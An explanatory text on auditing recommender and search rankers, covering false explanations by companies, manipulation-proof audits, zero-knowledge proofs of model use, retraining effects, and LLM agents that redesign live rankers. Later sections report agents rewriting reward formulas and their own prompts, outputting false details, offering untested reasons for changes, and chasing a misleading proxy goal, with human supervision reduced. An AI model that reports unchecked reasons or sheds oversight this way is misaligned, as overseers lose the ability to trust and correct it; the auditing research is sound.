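With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five trials find the bump with probability 0.92. The number of trials needed rises steeply when several signals can change together, and ten signals need about 20,000 for a similar result. A company can easily run its own ranker that often, but a hotel owner who has to edit a live page can't.

Restricting the model also helps. Google's engineers design their signals to be monotonic, which would rule out ranker B. The owner would then know, without any chart, that more photos can't lower the score. But rankers A and C are both monotonic, so the owner still couldn't tell from the attribution whether a sixth photo would help. In a linear model, the attribution methods recover the response exactly, so this problem doesn't arise.

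*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that when a group of features is correlated, separate attributions for each feature can fail even for extremely simple functions, while a single attribution for the whole group can succeed. A search engine could likewise report one figure for links and clicks together, but a site owner would not learn which of the two mattered.

### The bouncer problem

A company might also lie about its reasons. In *The Bouncer Problem*, Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) compare such a company to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away for their skin colour but invents another reason, such as their shoes. They ask whether someone who sees only decisions and explanations can detect the lie.

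Their assumptions make lying harder than it usually is. Every explanation must be true of the person, fit the decision and amount to a general rule, such as "nobody in white shoes gets in". A company whose decision uses some inputs it wants to hide can still lie. It builds a second model that uses only legitimate inputs and gives the same decision for this person, then explains that model instead of the one it used.

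For any one person, there is always a model that uses only the legitimate inputs and gives the required answer. If there are two possible decisions, exactly half of all functions of those inputs do this. The person therefore can't detect the lie from a single explanation, however carefully they check it.

Comparing explanations given to several people can expose a false one, because a lying company invents a new model for each person. If a bouncer blames white shoes for turning someone away but admits somebody else in white shoes, the shoes were not the reason. Le Merrer and Trédan call two people an incoherent pair if they match on every legitimate input but get different decisions. They prove that such a pair exists if and only if the decisions depend on hidden inputs. Finding one pair therefore proves that there are hidden inputs, but an auditor who finds none can't be certain the company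 is honest without trying every possible input.

Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 small networks on German credit data to see how long a search might take. They treated employment, age, foreign status, and sex and marital status as the hidden inputs. Replacing one applicant's values for all four with another's changed the decision in 4.25% of cases. Replacing only sex and marital status changed it in 0.27%. They estimate that a user would need to test 160 pairs in the first case and 2,555 in the second to be 99% confident that no hidden discrimination exists. If each pair is an independent trial, the figures would be somewhat lower, about 106 and 1,700. Few users could test that many pairs alone, and the company could block anyone who sent so many queries.

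The same trick would work in search. A hotel site could demote hotels that don't buy its ads and tell the owners that the reason is dark photos. If two hotels match on every signal the site admits to using, but the one that buys ads ranks higher, the owners can expose the lie by comparing them.

Recommendations are harder to check because, as Le Merrer and Trédan note, recommending one item doesn't rule out recommending another. Two recommendations therefore don't contradict each other as "enter" and "stay out" do. Claims about order are easier to contradict, because post A can't be both above and below post B in one list. But feeds are personal, and a company could always cite some other difference between two people's histories. Auditors would need test accounts whose histories differ only in the input they suspect. The auditors who caught TikTok giving false reasons about comments had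 an easier task, since those reasons weren't true of the account.

### Auditing a model that its owner can change

Auditors can also ignore the explanations and measure the decisions. For instance, a regulator might ask whether a search engine puts articles by small publishers on its first page as often as articles by large ones. Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, study measures of this form:

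μ = P(yes | group 1) − P(yes | group 2)

Here "yes" could mean that an article appears on the first page. The auditor submits inputs, sees a yes or no for each, and knows what class of model the company uses, such as linear functions. After the audit, the company may switch to any other model in the class, but the new model must give the same answers to the submitted inputs because the auditor could submit them again. Yan and Zhang call an audit manipulation-proof if no such switch can move μ more than a chosen distance ε from the auditor's estimate.

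Random sampling can estimate μ to within ε with a number of queries proportional to 1/ε², but it doesn't prevent manipulation. Suppose small publishers have 200 articles, all on the first page, and the auditor checks 100 at random. The auditor correctly reports 100%. If the company's model is flexible enough, the company can then remove the other 100 articles from the first page, cutting the true figure to 50% without changing any audited answer.

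When the class of models is simple, an auditor can do much better by choosing queries cleverly. In a linear model, the auditor can vary one signal at a time and repeatedly halve the interval in which the answer flips from no to yes. Ten halvings narrow the interval to about a thousandth of its original width, so a model with ten signals takes roughly 100 queries. By comparison, 1/ε² is 10,000 for an error of one percentage point. Once the auditor has located the boundary between yes and no, the company has hardly any room to change the model without contradicting its earlier answers. But the auditor must submit made-up combinations of signals, which is difficult on a live platform, where each input is a real page or a real account's history.

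This advantage disappears for very flexible models, as Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) show in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*. If the models in the class can fit any pattern of answers, the values that μ could take after the audit span a range of

2 − (audited share of group 1 + audited share of group 2)

Auditing 10% of each group leaves a range of 1.8 out of a possible 2. The range depends on how many inputs the auditor chose but not on which ones, because in such a class the model's answer for one article gives no information about its answer for any other. No strategy can therefore beat random sampling. The researchers reach the same conclusion for models that can fit any answers to the audited inputs and still be accurate elsewhere, as large modern models often can.

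They also measured the range on three datasets after random audits of 10% of the data. The range was very small for linear models on the two larger datasets, but came close to 2 for the most flexible models on two of the three. The tests included gradient-boosted trees, the family that LambdaMART belongs to. Even a company that doesn't manipulate anything is harder to audit if its models are complex. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) proves that, however an auditor chooses its queries, it needs a minimum number that grows with the complexity of the model class.

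These results describe what a company could do, but few companies would rebuild a ranker just to defeat one audit. They also concern yes-or-no decisions, while a ranker produces whole lists. In one respect, a live feed is harder to audit than the theorems assume, because new posts arrive all the time. If an auditor submits the same input twice and gets different answers, the new posts may be the cause, so the difference doesn't show that the model has changed.

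Godinot and colleagues argue that regulators need access to more than a model's outputs. A regulator with a copy of the model could run it on as many inputs as it liked instead of guessing the outputs it hadn't seen. It would still need a way to confirm that the company was serving the same model to the public.

### How many observations a small difference takes

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether two groups of accounts have the same exposure to political posts, measured as the share of visits in which one appears among the first ten posts. The true shares are 50% and 51%. A standard approximation for the number of observations needed in each group is

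n = 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

p is the share and d is the difference. The 16 comes from the conventional 5% risk of reporting a difference that doesn't exist and 80% chance, or power, of detecting one that does. Here n = 16 × 0.25 / 0.0001 = 40,000 observations per group, or 80,000 in total. Detecting a difference of five points would take only 1,600 per group, while detecting half a point would take 160,000.

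The formula assumes that the observations are independent, but feeds loaded from the same account resemble one another. An auditor who uses 400 accounts per group and loads the feed 100 times from each gets 40,000 observations per group. If the correlation between feeds from the same account is 0.05, the auditor needs about six times as many observations (1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95), or roughly 240,000 per group.

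The ranker also has to stay the same during the audit. Suppose the audit takes ten days and the company replaces the ranker after five. If the gap between the groups was two points before the change and zero afterwards, the auditor will probably report a gap of about one point, which neither ranker had. If each ranker favoured a different group by one point, the auditor will probably find no gap. Observing one group in the first five days and the other in the last five would be worse, because a change that affected everyone would look like a difference between the groups. Observing both groups at once avoids that error, but the result is still an average over two rankers. If the company changes its ranker every day, the auditor needs 80,000 observations a day to measure each version.

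### Proving which model ranked a feed

Cryptography offers a way to confirm that a company is using the model it submitted for audit, even if the parameters stay secret. In a zero-knowledge proof, the company shows that it performed a stated calculation correctly on secret numbers without revealing them. For a feed, the procedure could work like this:

1. The company publishes the ranker's structure and a hash of its parameters. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and in practice nobody can find a different file with the same hash.
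2. When someone opens the feed, the company runs the ranker on the signals for each post and obtains the scores.
3. The company produces a proof that parameters with the published hash give those scores for those signals.
4. The person's own software checks the proof against the hash, the signals and the scores.

In April 2023, Daniel Kang and three colleagues demonstrated this for Twitter's ranking model in *Empowering Users to Verify Twitter's Algorithmic Integrity with zkml*. Checking a proof took 8.4 milliseconds on a standard laptop. They also proposed a spot check in which someone who suspects that Twitter has hidden a tweet could request proofs of the scores for that tweet and for the tweets in their timeline, then compare them. If the missing tweet scored higher than those shown, something other than the ranking model kept it out.

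To make a proof, software translates the calculation into a large grid of whole numbers with rules that connect them. For example, to prove that 17 divided by 5 is 3 when rounded down, the software adds the remainder, 2, to the grid. The rules require that 17 = 3 × 5 + 2 and that the remainder is between 0 and 4. The software then encodes the grid as polynomials. Two different polynomials agree at relatively few points, so a check at a random point will almost certainly catch a false calculation. The person's software can therefore check the result without repeating the work, and *zkLLMPoT* (2026) points out that this lets users verify a proof without computing resources like the prover's.

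Such proofs remove the freedom to switch models, which the theorems on manipulation assume. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) describes a scheme in which a company publishes its model's test results with a proof that includes a hash of the model's parameters. The model's later outputs come with proofs that include the same hash. If the company swaps the model, it can no longer produce proofs that match the audited hash.

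The main obstacle is the time and memory needed to make the proofs. *ZKML* (Chen, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, 2024) presented the first software that could make them for realistic models, including Twitter's. The largest model it could handle with less than a terabyte of memory was a reduced version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. In September 2023, Kang wrote on X that the technique was too slow in practice because it took six hours for the Twitter model.

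Such proofs have since become much faster to produce. One saving in computation comes from matrix multiplication, which makes up much of a neural network's computation. Multiplying a 100 × 1,000 matrix by a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix takes 100 million multiplications. With the method in *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025), the number of rules to check grows with the combined size of the two matrices, which is 1.1 million entries. According to *Speaking at AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a researcher's summary of a talk, proving GPT-2's output now takes 1.5 seconds per token, down from 3,600 seconds three years earlier.

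According to the same summary, producing a proof usually takes more than 1,000 times as much computing as running the model. If each score took 1.5 seconds to prove, a feed that chose from 1,000 candidates would need 25 minutes of computing every time someone opened it. A large platform could provide proofs for a sample of requests, or for people who asked, but probably not for everyone. Smaller services have fewer recommendations to prove. Giza, a company that develops this technology, describes a news site that attaches a proof to every recommendation, which readers' browsers can check. The site's algorithm is public, so the proofs don't need to hide it, but they save readers from running it themselves.

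In *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024) extended the idea to training. In their system, ZKAudit, the company also commits to its training data and proves that training on those data produced the parameters. It can then answer an auditor's questions about the data or the model, with a proof for each answer. They tested ZKAudit on a small recommender trained on about 900,000 film ratings. One audit estimated how high a film ranked among all the films, to check whether the company had suppressed it. An estimate to within five percentage points took 600 samples and cost $0.42. Narrowing the error to one point took 14,979 samples and cost $10.59. Both figures are about 25 times larger, which matches the 1/ε² rule.

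A more ambitious audit, which trains the recommender twice under different conditions and compares the results, cost $8,456. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues put this at 0.07% of the average cost of a financial audit for an S&P 500 company, but the recommender was tiny. Most of the money went on proving the two training runs, at about half a cent per rating for each run. At that rate, proving one run on a billion examples would cost nearly $5 million, and a commercial feed would use a larger model and retrain it repeatedly.

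A valid proof establishes that certain parameters produced a score, but those parameters could still be unfair. A company could train a ranker to bury small publishers, publish its hash and honestly prove every score. The proof also doesn't explain why the model gave a particular score. If the spot check shows that the missing tweet got a low score, the person knows only that the score came from the committed model.

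The proof also does not establish that the inputs are accurate. If the company records a signal as 0.02 when the true value is 0.2, it can still prove that it calculated the score correctly from 0.02. Chen and colleagues therefore say that a full audit also needs verified databases. They do not formally prove that the grid of numbers represents the original model correctly, so someone has to check that as well. ZKAudit can prove that a company used certain training data, but it does not protect against manipulated data.

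Other parts of the feed need their own proofs. Kang and colleagues covered only the ranking model, not retrieval or re-ranking.

Finally, a commitment covers one set of parameters. If a company retrains its ranker every night, the hash changes each time, and an audit of Monday's ranker doesn't apply to Tuesday's. The company could prove that it trained both the same way, but the auditor would still have to test whether Tuesday's ranker treats small publishers as Monday's did.

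## Ranking systems that update themselves

How much a ranker can change from one day to the next depends on what the company has automated. Some companies only refit the same model to newer data. Others run programs that rewrite the model's code or change its training objective. The more a company automates, the sooner an explanation of its ranker can go out of date.

### Four levels of self-change

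The simplest form of self-updating is scheduled retraining, in which a program regularly fits the same model to newer data. The fitted numbers change, but the design and goal don't. Google's Navboost table works on the same principle. As its 13-month window moves forward, a page can lose old clicks and drop in the results, even if nobody has edited the page or the code. According to the Department of Justice notes, Google's machine learning models have been using less and less data, such as 90 or 60 days' worth. A shorter window follows current behaviour more closely, but successive versions of the model share less data.

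In online learning, the model updates continuously as new events arrive. *On the Factory Floor* (Anil, Gadanho and colleagues, 2022) describes Google's model for predicting clicks on search ads, which has billions of parameters. It trains on the log of past ads once, in chronological order, and then keeps learning from new ones. The model makes a prediction for each example before training on it, which gives engineers a running measure of its accuracy on data it hasn't seen. For the query "yarn for sale", the model might estimate a 15.3% chance of a click on one shop's ad and 10.4% on another's, and these estimates can change as people's behaviour changes.

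A system that explores sometimes shows an item to collect data on it, even though another item has a higher predicted value. Suppose video A has 300 clicks from 1,000 showings and video B has 2 from 10, but B's true click rate is 40%. A system that always shows the video with the higher observed rate will keep choosing A and never collect the data needed to correct its estimate for B. Bandit algorithms avoid this. One of them, Thompson sampling, randomly draws a plausible click rate for each video, given the data so far, and shows the video with the higher draw. Ten showings leave a wide range of plausible rates for B, so B sometimes gets the higher draw. As data accumulate, the system shows the better video almost every time.

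Reinforcement learning also learns from the results of its own actions, but it can account for delayed effects. YouTube ranks videos on its watch page this way (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Self-Evolving Recommendation System*). The model estimates Q(s, a), the long-term value of showing the candidate videos in order a to a user in state s. That value is the sum of rewards, which a formula calculates from what people do during a session.

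Automated redesign changes the model's code, training method or goal. Google has used a limited form of this for years. Anil and colleagues had a program search a fixed set of options for the widths of the ads model's layers, which cut the time per training step by 16%. In 2026, several companies described systems in which language models write new code instead of choosing from fixed options.

### Position bias

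At every level, the ranker learns from data that it helped to produce. Nayak illustrated the resulting feedback loop with the query "currency conversion". The first link might be perfectly reasonable without being better than the second, but it will get more clicks because more people see it. Suppose everyone sees result 1, and half of searchers see result 2:

| | Share who see it | Share of those who click | Raw click rate | Click rate ÷ visibility |
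|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result 1 | 100% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Result 2 | 50% | 30% | 15% | 30% |

A ranker that learns from raw click rates keeps result 1 (20%) above result 2 (15%), although people who see both prefer result 2. The ranker then gets the same order from the next month's clicks. More data doesn't help, because it only measures the two rates more precisely. Dividing each rate by the share of people who saw the result puts result 2 first.

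The raw click rates support whichever order the system started with. If result 2 starts on top instead, its raw click rate is 30%, while result 1, which only half of searchers now see, gets 10%.

To make the correction, engineers need to estimate visibility, which they can do by swapping the two results for a few randomly chosen searchers. Result 2 gets 30% on top and 15% below, so the lower position must be half as visible. A bad estimate can leave the problem in place. If engineers put visibility at 80% instead of 50%, result 2's corrected rate would be only 19%, and result 1 would stay on top.

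A Google engineer modified the early click signal to account for link position, according to the Department of Justice notes. For search ads, Google splits its prediction between two models. A large model represents the quality of the ad, and a small one represents its presentation, including its position and any bold text. The system can run the large model once per ad and the small model hundreds of times to compare layouts.

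### Performative prediction and stable points

The two self-confirming orders are examples of stable points, an idea from the theory of performative prediction. This theory, which Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt introduced in *Performative Prediction* (2020), covers models whose predictions change the outcomes they predict. Let D(θ) be the data that people generate when a company uses a model with parameters θ. Each round of retraining finds the parameters that best fit the data produced under the previous ones:

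θₖ₊₁ = the θ with the lowest average loss on D(θₖ)

A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces gives the same model back.

Suppose a recommender predicts what share of users will play a video, and promotes the video more when the prediction is higher. Without promotion, 10% would play it, and each percentage point in the prediction adds half a point to the true share. If the model first predicts 40%, the true share is 10 + 20 = 30%. After retraining, the model predicts 30% and the true share is 25%, then 22.5%, and so on towards 20%. At 20% the prediction is exactly right, so retraining changes nothing. An accuracy test can't reveal that half of these plays happen only because of the prediction.

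If each point of prediction added 1.2 points instead, predictions would climb from 40% to 58% to 80% and soon reach 100%. The general condition for retraining to settle on a unique stable point, as the review *Performative Prediction* (2023) gives it, is

ε < γ / β

ε is how much the data change when the model changes, γ is how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and β is how quickly the slope of the loss can change. With squared error in the video example, the condition is that raising the prediction by one point raises plays by less than one point.

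The condition requires a loss with a single well-defined minimum, which neural networks generally lack. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) addresses this by assuming that the data depend on the network's predictions instead of its parameters. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the definition of stability to random mixtures of models, because a stable model may not exist, or may be too hard to compute, when the model's influence is strong. A stable model may also not be the best one, since a different model might lead people to behave in ways that give better results.

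*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) proves a more reassuring theorem. It assumes that some part of what the model predicts, such as the quality of an item, doesn't depend on the model. With a suitable penalty on large parameters, retraining then converges to the direction of this stable signal, however strong the model's influence is. The order a linear ranker produces depends only on the direction of its parameters, because doubling every parameter just doubles every score. But a stable signal isn't necessarily good. For example, a misleading thumbnail's appeal is stable if it attracts clicks wherever it appears.

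People who make content also respond to ranking. In *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, Clementson (2026) argues that ranking rewards some messages, people who post learn what spreads, and the content available to everyone gradually changes. This could happen even if a ranked feed doesn't change a user's opinions, as in Meta's 2020 election experiments. The article is a commentary that proposes a plausible mechanism but doesn't measure the size of its effect.

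Web publishers have responded to search rankings in both harmful and useful ways. Content farms were a response to Google's link signal. As phones became popular, Google encouraged web developers to build mobile-friendly sites by telling them it would rank such sites highly in searches from phones. It has also dropped signals that became less effective as the web changed. A signal can therefore stop measuring what it used to measure, even if its formula stays the same.

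### Two trainings of one model

Retraining can produce a different ranker even without new data. A large network has so many parameters that many different settings fit the training data equally well, which researchers call underspecification. Small random differences between training runs determine which of these settings each run reaches. *Anti-Distillation* (2020) explains that even runs that start from identical parameters can differ, because a system spread over many machines processes examples and applies updates in a partly random order.

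Two such runs can have the same average accuracy but disagree about individual items. Google's engineers measure the disagreement with the relative prediction difference:

difference = average over items of |p₁ − p₂| / ((p₁ + p₂) / 2)

If one model predicts a 10% chance of a click and its twin predicts 12%, the difference for that item is 0.02 / 0.11, or 18%. Shamir and Lin (2022), in *Real World Large Scale Recommendation Systems Reproducibility and Smooth Activations*, report differences of 20% or more, and say that more training data doesn't reduce them. Anil and colleagues give figures for Google's search ads model:

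| Version | Difference between two trainings |
|---|---|
| Original network | 17% |
| Average of three networks | 12% |
| Average of several networks trained to differ from each other | 10% |
| Single network with smoother internal functions | Below 10% |

The last version replaced ReLU, which has a sharp corner at zero, with a function that rounds off the corner. This also made the model slightly more accurate.

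A difference of 17% can change more or less than 17% of the order, depending on how close the ads' percentages are. In a second training, the two yarn ads, at 15.3% and 10.4%, would probably keep their order, but ads at 15.3% and 14.5% could easily swap places.

The gap can grow after launch. If one of two twin models shows an ad that the other leaves out, only the first model's future training data will include people's reactions to that ad. The gap also makes engineers' tests harder to interpret. Shamir and Lin warn that an experimental model can do well in a live test and then lose its advantage when engineers retrain the same design for launch.

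### When an explanation survives retraining

Two models can also make the same prediction for different reasons. Anil and colleagues describe a model A, trained on data that mostly showed popular ads in high positions, which wrongly learned that position causes clicks. Model B's data first showed popular ads in low positions, and it learned that relevance matters. Both predict the same click rate for the popular ads, but A will undervalue useful ads in lower positions. A faithful explanation would attribute the prediction to position in A and to relevance in B, so an explanation of A would no longer be correct if retraining produced B.

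Google reduced this problem by penalising the model for average errors in unusual groups of examples, such as popular ads at the bottom of the page. These examples help to separate the effect of an ad's position from its relevance. Disagreement between two trainings of the model fell by 85% on how many ads to show above the search results, with almost no loss of accuracy. The networks still differed, but this had less effect on what people saw.

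A company could test an explanation by training its ranker twice on the same data and explaining both versions. If the explanations differ, at least one describes something that arose by chance in training. If they match, the behavior they describe more likely comes from the data or the design, and the company can check whether the explanation still holds for next month's data. Outsiders can't run this test without the training data and a lot of computing power.

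Explanations last longest when they concern parts of the system that retraining does not change, such as a hand-built curve or a requirement that more links never lower a score. To explain a past ranking from a system that learns online, engineers need a copy of the parameters saved when the ranking was made, because the parameters have changed since. If the system uses a bandit algorithm, an item's position may be partly due to a random draw. The same score may also mean something different after engineers redesign the system's goal.

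### YouTube's two agents

YouTube has automated changes to the goal as well as the model. Wang and colleagues describe the work as two nested searches. A training program finds the parameters θ that best achieve a proxy goal under a configuration Φ, which includes the network's design, the training algorithm and the reward formula. The outer search looks for the configuration whose trained model does best on the company's main business metrics, M, in live use:

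θ*(Φ) = the θ with the lowest loss under configuration Φ

Φ* = the Φ with the highest M(θ*(Φ)), within limits on cost

Engineers used to do the outer search. YouTube now uses two agents for it, which are programs built around Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The offline agent runs every five minutes to propose changes, start training jobs and score the results on logged data. The online agent runs once a day to rank the candidates, put the best into live experiments and end experiments that no longer look promising. Its instructions include guardrails, such as a 1% limit on increases in a certain metric. Both agents use an Experiment Journal that records every configuration with its offline score and any live results. This lets the offline agent avoid changes like those that looked good on logged data but failed with users.

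The offline agent works in three roles, because a single prompt covering the whole codebase caused the language model to output false details. One role changes the training algorithm and another changes the network. Both can compare candidates by loss, since the goal stays the same.

In the third role, the agent rewrites the reward formula. It queries user logs for patterns, such as whether videos that people share also have longer watch times, then proposes a formula and trains a model on it. A model can have a low loss just because its goal is easy, so the agent can't compare losses here. It uses a separate proxy metric, such as how closely the model's predictions match which videos people watch for a long time.

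One new formula multiplied the old reward by an extra factor:

old reward = (A + B) × C

new reward = N × (A + B) × C

N depends on whether the user is actively engaging with content on the site. If N is 1 for one view and 0.5 for another, and everything else is equal, the reward for the second is half the reward for the first.

Wang and colleagues report these changes in live metrics, with 95% confidence intervals:

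| Change | YouTube-wide metric | Metric for one main part of YouTube |
|---|---|---|
| New training algorithm | +0.06% (0.03 to 0.09) | +0.12% (0.05 to 0.19) |
| Training four times faster | −0.01% (−0.05 to 0.03) | +0.06% (−0.02 to 0.13) |
| Training twice as fast again | +0.01% (−0.03 to 0.05) | +0.09% (0.04 to 0.15) |
| Gated network | +0.06% (0.02 to 0.11) | +0.14% (0.08 to 0.21) |
| Refined gate | −0.02% (−0.05 to 0.01) | +0.12% (0.05 to 0.19) |
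| New reward formula | +0.05% (0.02 to 0.08) | +0.17% (0.13 to 0.22) |
| New settings in the reward | +0.05% (0.01 to 0.08) | +0.21% (0.13 to 0.29) |

On another part of YouTube, with different data and a different model, a new network design raised the local metric by 1.10% (0.98 to 1.22) and the YouTube-wide metric by 0.08% (0.04 to 0.13). A new training algorithm there raised the local metric by 0.16% (0.06 to 0.26) and the YouTube-wide metric by 0.03% (0.01 to 0.05).

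These percentages are small, but so are the gains from most manual changes. On average, the agents' improvements beat 64% of the manual launches from the previous six months on the YouTube-wide metric and 73% on the local one. The new reward settings took two weeks to find, after engineers had spent months looking for settings that improved both metrics.

The agents run about 100 experiments a week, compared with 1 to 10 by hand. Language model use cost about $20,000 over six months. People supply the initial research idea and review the metrics at the end.

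### Readable changes and untested reasons

In one way, this system is easier to follow than an ordinary learned ranker. A typical change affects about ten of the roughly thousand lines in the model definition, and each proposal comes with a short explanation. An engineer can read the new reward formula, disagree with it and remove N.

However, an engineer can't tell from the code what the ranker will learn. The code shows that the gated network multiplies one set of 32 numbers by another set of numbers between 0 and 1, so the second set can suppress parts of the first. But only training determines which parts the gate suppresses, and they may differ in another training run.

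The stated reason is also only a conjecture, because the language model gives it before any experiment has taken place, in response to a prompt for why the change is "potentially useful". The agents then keep or drop the change according to its metrics, so a change that works for some other reason still goes into the journal as a success.

*AgentX* (2026) describes a similar system at the Chinese video company Kuaishou. In one experiment, an agent added a gate that multiplied a signal x by tanh(Vx), and the model's accuracy score rose by 0.0003. The agent had to state in advance what a working gate should look like in the training logs. The logs instead showed values near zero throughout, so the system didn't record the gain as a success. V had started so small that tanh(Vx) was almost zero, which meant the gate blocked nearly everything and could hardly learn. The next version used x × (1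 + tanh(Vx)), which passes x through almost unchanged when V is small. Accuracy rose by 0.0022, and the logs matched the stated mechanism.

A system that checked only accuracy would have accepted the first version and its false explanation. Kuaishou's check is the best safeguard of its kind among the 2026 systems, though *AgentX* describes using it for offline model research, not for every change to the live feed. *Let the Agent Steer* (2026) describes a weaker safeguard, which rejects any proposal that doesn't cite specific past experiments. Engineers can check those citations, but the proposal's reasoning may still be wrong.

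Even the main business metrics are proxies for user satisfaction. Running many experiments also produces some gains by chance. If 100 live experiments tested changes with no effect, two or three would still show a significant gain on any given metric. The interval for one launch isn't adjusted for how many other candidates failed, so some of the gains in the table are probably overstated.

Engineers also rely on experiments to understand the agents themselves. Wang and colleagues removed parts of the prompt and compared the results over six runs each. Agents without the record of past experiments did much worse. The researchers also describe telling the model that it is an expert as critical, but the intervals for the results with and without that instruction overlap almost completely.

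### Other systems in 2026

Kuaishou has deployed AgentX, which in three weeks turned 374 ideas into 10 changes fit for launch. The company reports a 0.561% gain in time spent in the app. A change that seriously harms a guardrail metric is blocked, and one that does moderate harm goes to human review. AgentX also rewrites the instructions of its own agents, and keeps a new version only if it scores better on a replay of the same tasks. An engineer who wants to know why AgentX proposed a change may therefore also need to know which version of the agent was running.

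Meta has reported several systems with different amounts of human control. *MLE Agents* (Li, Liang and Raj, 2026) describes agents that redesigned the model behind the search suggestions people see before they type anything. Over 31 days, the agents tested 1,097 changes and accepted 325. Engineers set the goal, reviewed the final model and ran the live test, in which search volume rose by 0.23%, plus or minus 0.15. The new model also made the page slower to appear, and speed was not part of the agents' goal.

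Every accepted change is a separate entry in the code history, so engineers can rebuild the ranker step by step from the original, but the list doesn't reliably show which changes helped. To be accepted, a change had to beat a retrained copy of the current model by 0.0005 on the error measure, which was about the average difference between runs of the same model. If these differences follow a bell curve, about 21% of changes with no real effect would pass, and the agents accepted 30% of all changes. The total improvement, 0.0224, was far too large to be luck, but many individual changes may have contributed nothing. Li and colleagues treat the acceptances as search decisions, not as confirmed improvements.

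An earlier version of these agents also had a misleading goal, which was to predict clicks better. The agents could improve their predictions on searches where users were plainly looking for a destination they already knew. People noticed that these gains didn't carry over to live use and changed the goal.

Meta's advertising systems have more checkpoints for engineers. In *Ranking Engineer Agent (REA)* (2026), engineers approve the experiment plan and computing budget. The company says that REA doubled average accuracy over baseline approaches across six models, but it doesn't define the measure, so the claim is hard to assess. *Agentic ML Exploration (A-MLE) for Ads Ranking* (Gao, Sunkara and colleagues, 2026) describes a deployed system in which an engineer can stop the work after every stage. Its published gains were measured offline. The agent sometimes promoted a change after a single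 training run, even though results varied enough between runs that it should have repeated the test.

*AutoLR* (2026) describes another deployment, which automates the work from research to a finished candidate, but engineers still decide what enters an A/B test and what reaches all users. *RecEvolve* (2026) reports a system that works continuously on a production retrieval model, and *NOVA* (2026) reports higher sales in a live test of a network that its agents designed. By contrast, the results for *Self-EvolveRec* come from research experiments in which a simulated user criticises the recommendations.

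*RecHarness* (2026) argues that language models waste expensive trials when they choose freely what to explore. It uses Thompson sampling to choose the type of change, and the language model only writes the code. Engineers can therefore inspect the rule that chooses the type of change.

People have the least control in systems whose agents act directly on the live service. *A/B Agent* (2026) describes a deployed system in which human experts can block a strategy that endangers the system, but don't modify strategies or judge their benefits. *CORAL* (Azhar, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta system that changes the settings of a live recommender every three days. On a video service, it sets how many candidates each retrieval source may contribute. Its first attempt produced a small gain in watch time, its second overcorrected and had no measurable effect, and a later version raised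 viewing sessions by 0.16% at no extra serving cost.

CORAL's changes are easy to read because they are numbers with known meanings, and the agent gives a reason and a confidence level for each. The evidence for those reasons is sometimes weak, because when no A/B result is available, the agent compares the days before a change with the days after it. With a three-day cycle, this can easily mean comparing weekdays with a weekend. A person currently supervises the system, but Azhar and colleagues plan to gradually replace that supervision with automatic checks on budgets, safety and the size of each change.

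## Experiments and outside audits on live platforms

Researchers can measure how a ranker affects people without understanding how it works. Suppose a survey finds that people who read X's For You feed are more conservative than people who read posts in chronological order. The feed may have changed their opinions, or conservatives may prefer it. If researchers randomly assign people to the two feeds, the groups will be alike on average in everything else, including traits that nobody measured. Any later difference between the groups that is too large to be chance must then come from the feed.

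Random assignment doesn't show how the feed caused the difference, because the experiment measures the combined effect of reordering posts, adding some from strangers and leaving others out. Twitter's own researchers had the same problem when they studied politics on the service.

### Twitter's study of political amplification

When Twitter introduced its ranked timeline in 2016, it left a randomly chosen 1% of users on a reverse-chronological feed. Huszár, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, compared this control group, which had nearly two million daily active accounts, with a sample of 4% of the other accounts. They defined the amplification of a set of tweets as

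amplification = (share of the ranked group reached / share of the chronological group reached) − 1

If a party's tweets reach 3% of the ranked group and 1% of the chronological group, their amplification is 200%.

The researchers measured amplification for tweets that 3,634 accounts of national legislators posted between April and August 2020. In six of the seven countries, the largest mainstream party on the right got more amplification than its counterpart on the left. The gap was widest in Canada (167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals) and the United Kingdom (176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour). The United States, Japan, France and Spain showed the same pattern, while the difference in Germany was not statistically significant.

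But when the researchers calculated amplification for each politician separately, they found no significant association with party. Both results can be true because politicians' audiences overlap. Suppose a left-wing party and a right-wing party have two politicians each, and every politician reaches 10 of 100 people in the chronological group and 20 of 100 in the ranked group. Each politician's amplification is then 100%. In the chronological group, nobody sees both politicians from the same party, so each party reaches 20 people. In the ranked group, the two left-wing politicians reach the same 20 people, so their party's amplification is 0%. The two right-wing politicians reach different people, 40 in all, so their party's amplification is 100%.

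Other results did not show a simple bias to the right. Far-left and far-right parties generally got less amplification than moderate ones. For American news articles, the result depended on which company's ratings of the outlets were used. With AllSides ratings, partisan outlets on both sides got more amplification than those in the centre, and the right got slightly more than the left. With Ad Fontes ratings, outlets on the left got noticeably less amplification than the others, at only 10.5%.

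Huszár and colleagues did not know why the right had an advantage, but suggested that parties might use Twitter in different ways. The ranker could have been responding to writing style, to how often a party's followers reply, or to something else that differs between parties. The experiment could not distinguish these explanations, even though some of the team worked at Twitter and had a control group that no outsider could match.

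The control group was also not fully separate from the ranked one, because people with chronological feeds still saw posts that the accounts they followed had found in ranked feeds and shared. This probably made the two groups more alike, so the true effects may be larger than the reported ones. Twitter had also used differences between the groups to improve its ranking, so the experiment had helped change the system it measured.

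### Switching X's feed on and off

A later experiment, *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), tested whether the feed changes what people think. The researchers worked without X's help, using a setting that lets users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned active American users to one of the two and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The main sample was the 4,965 people who completed the final survey.

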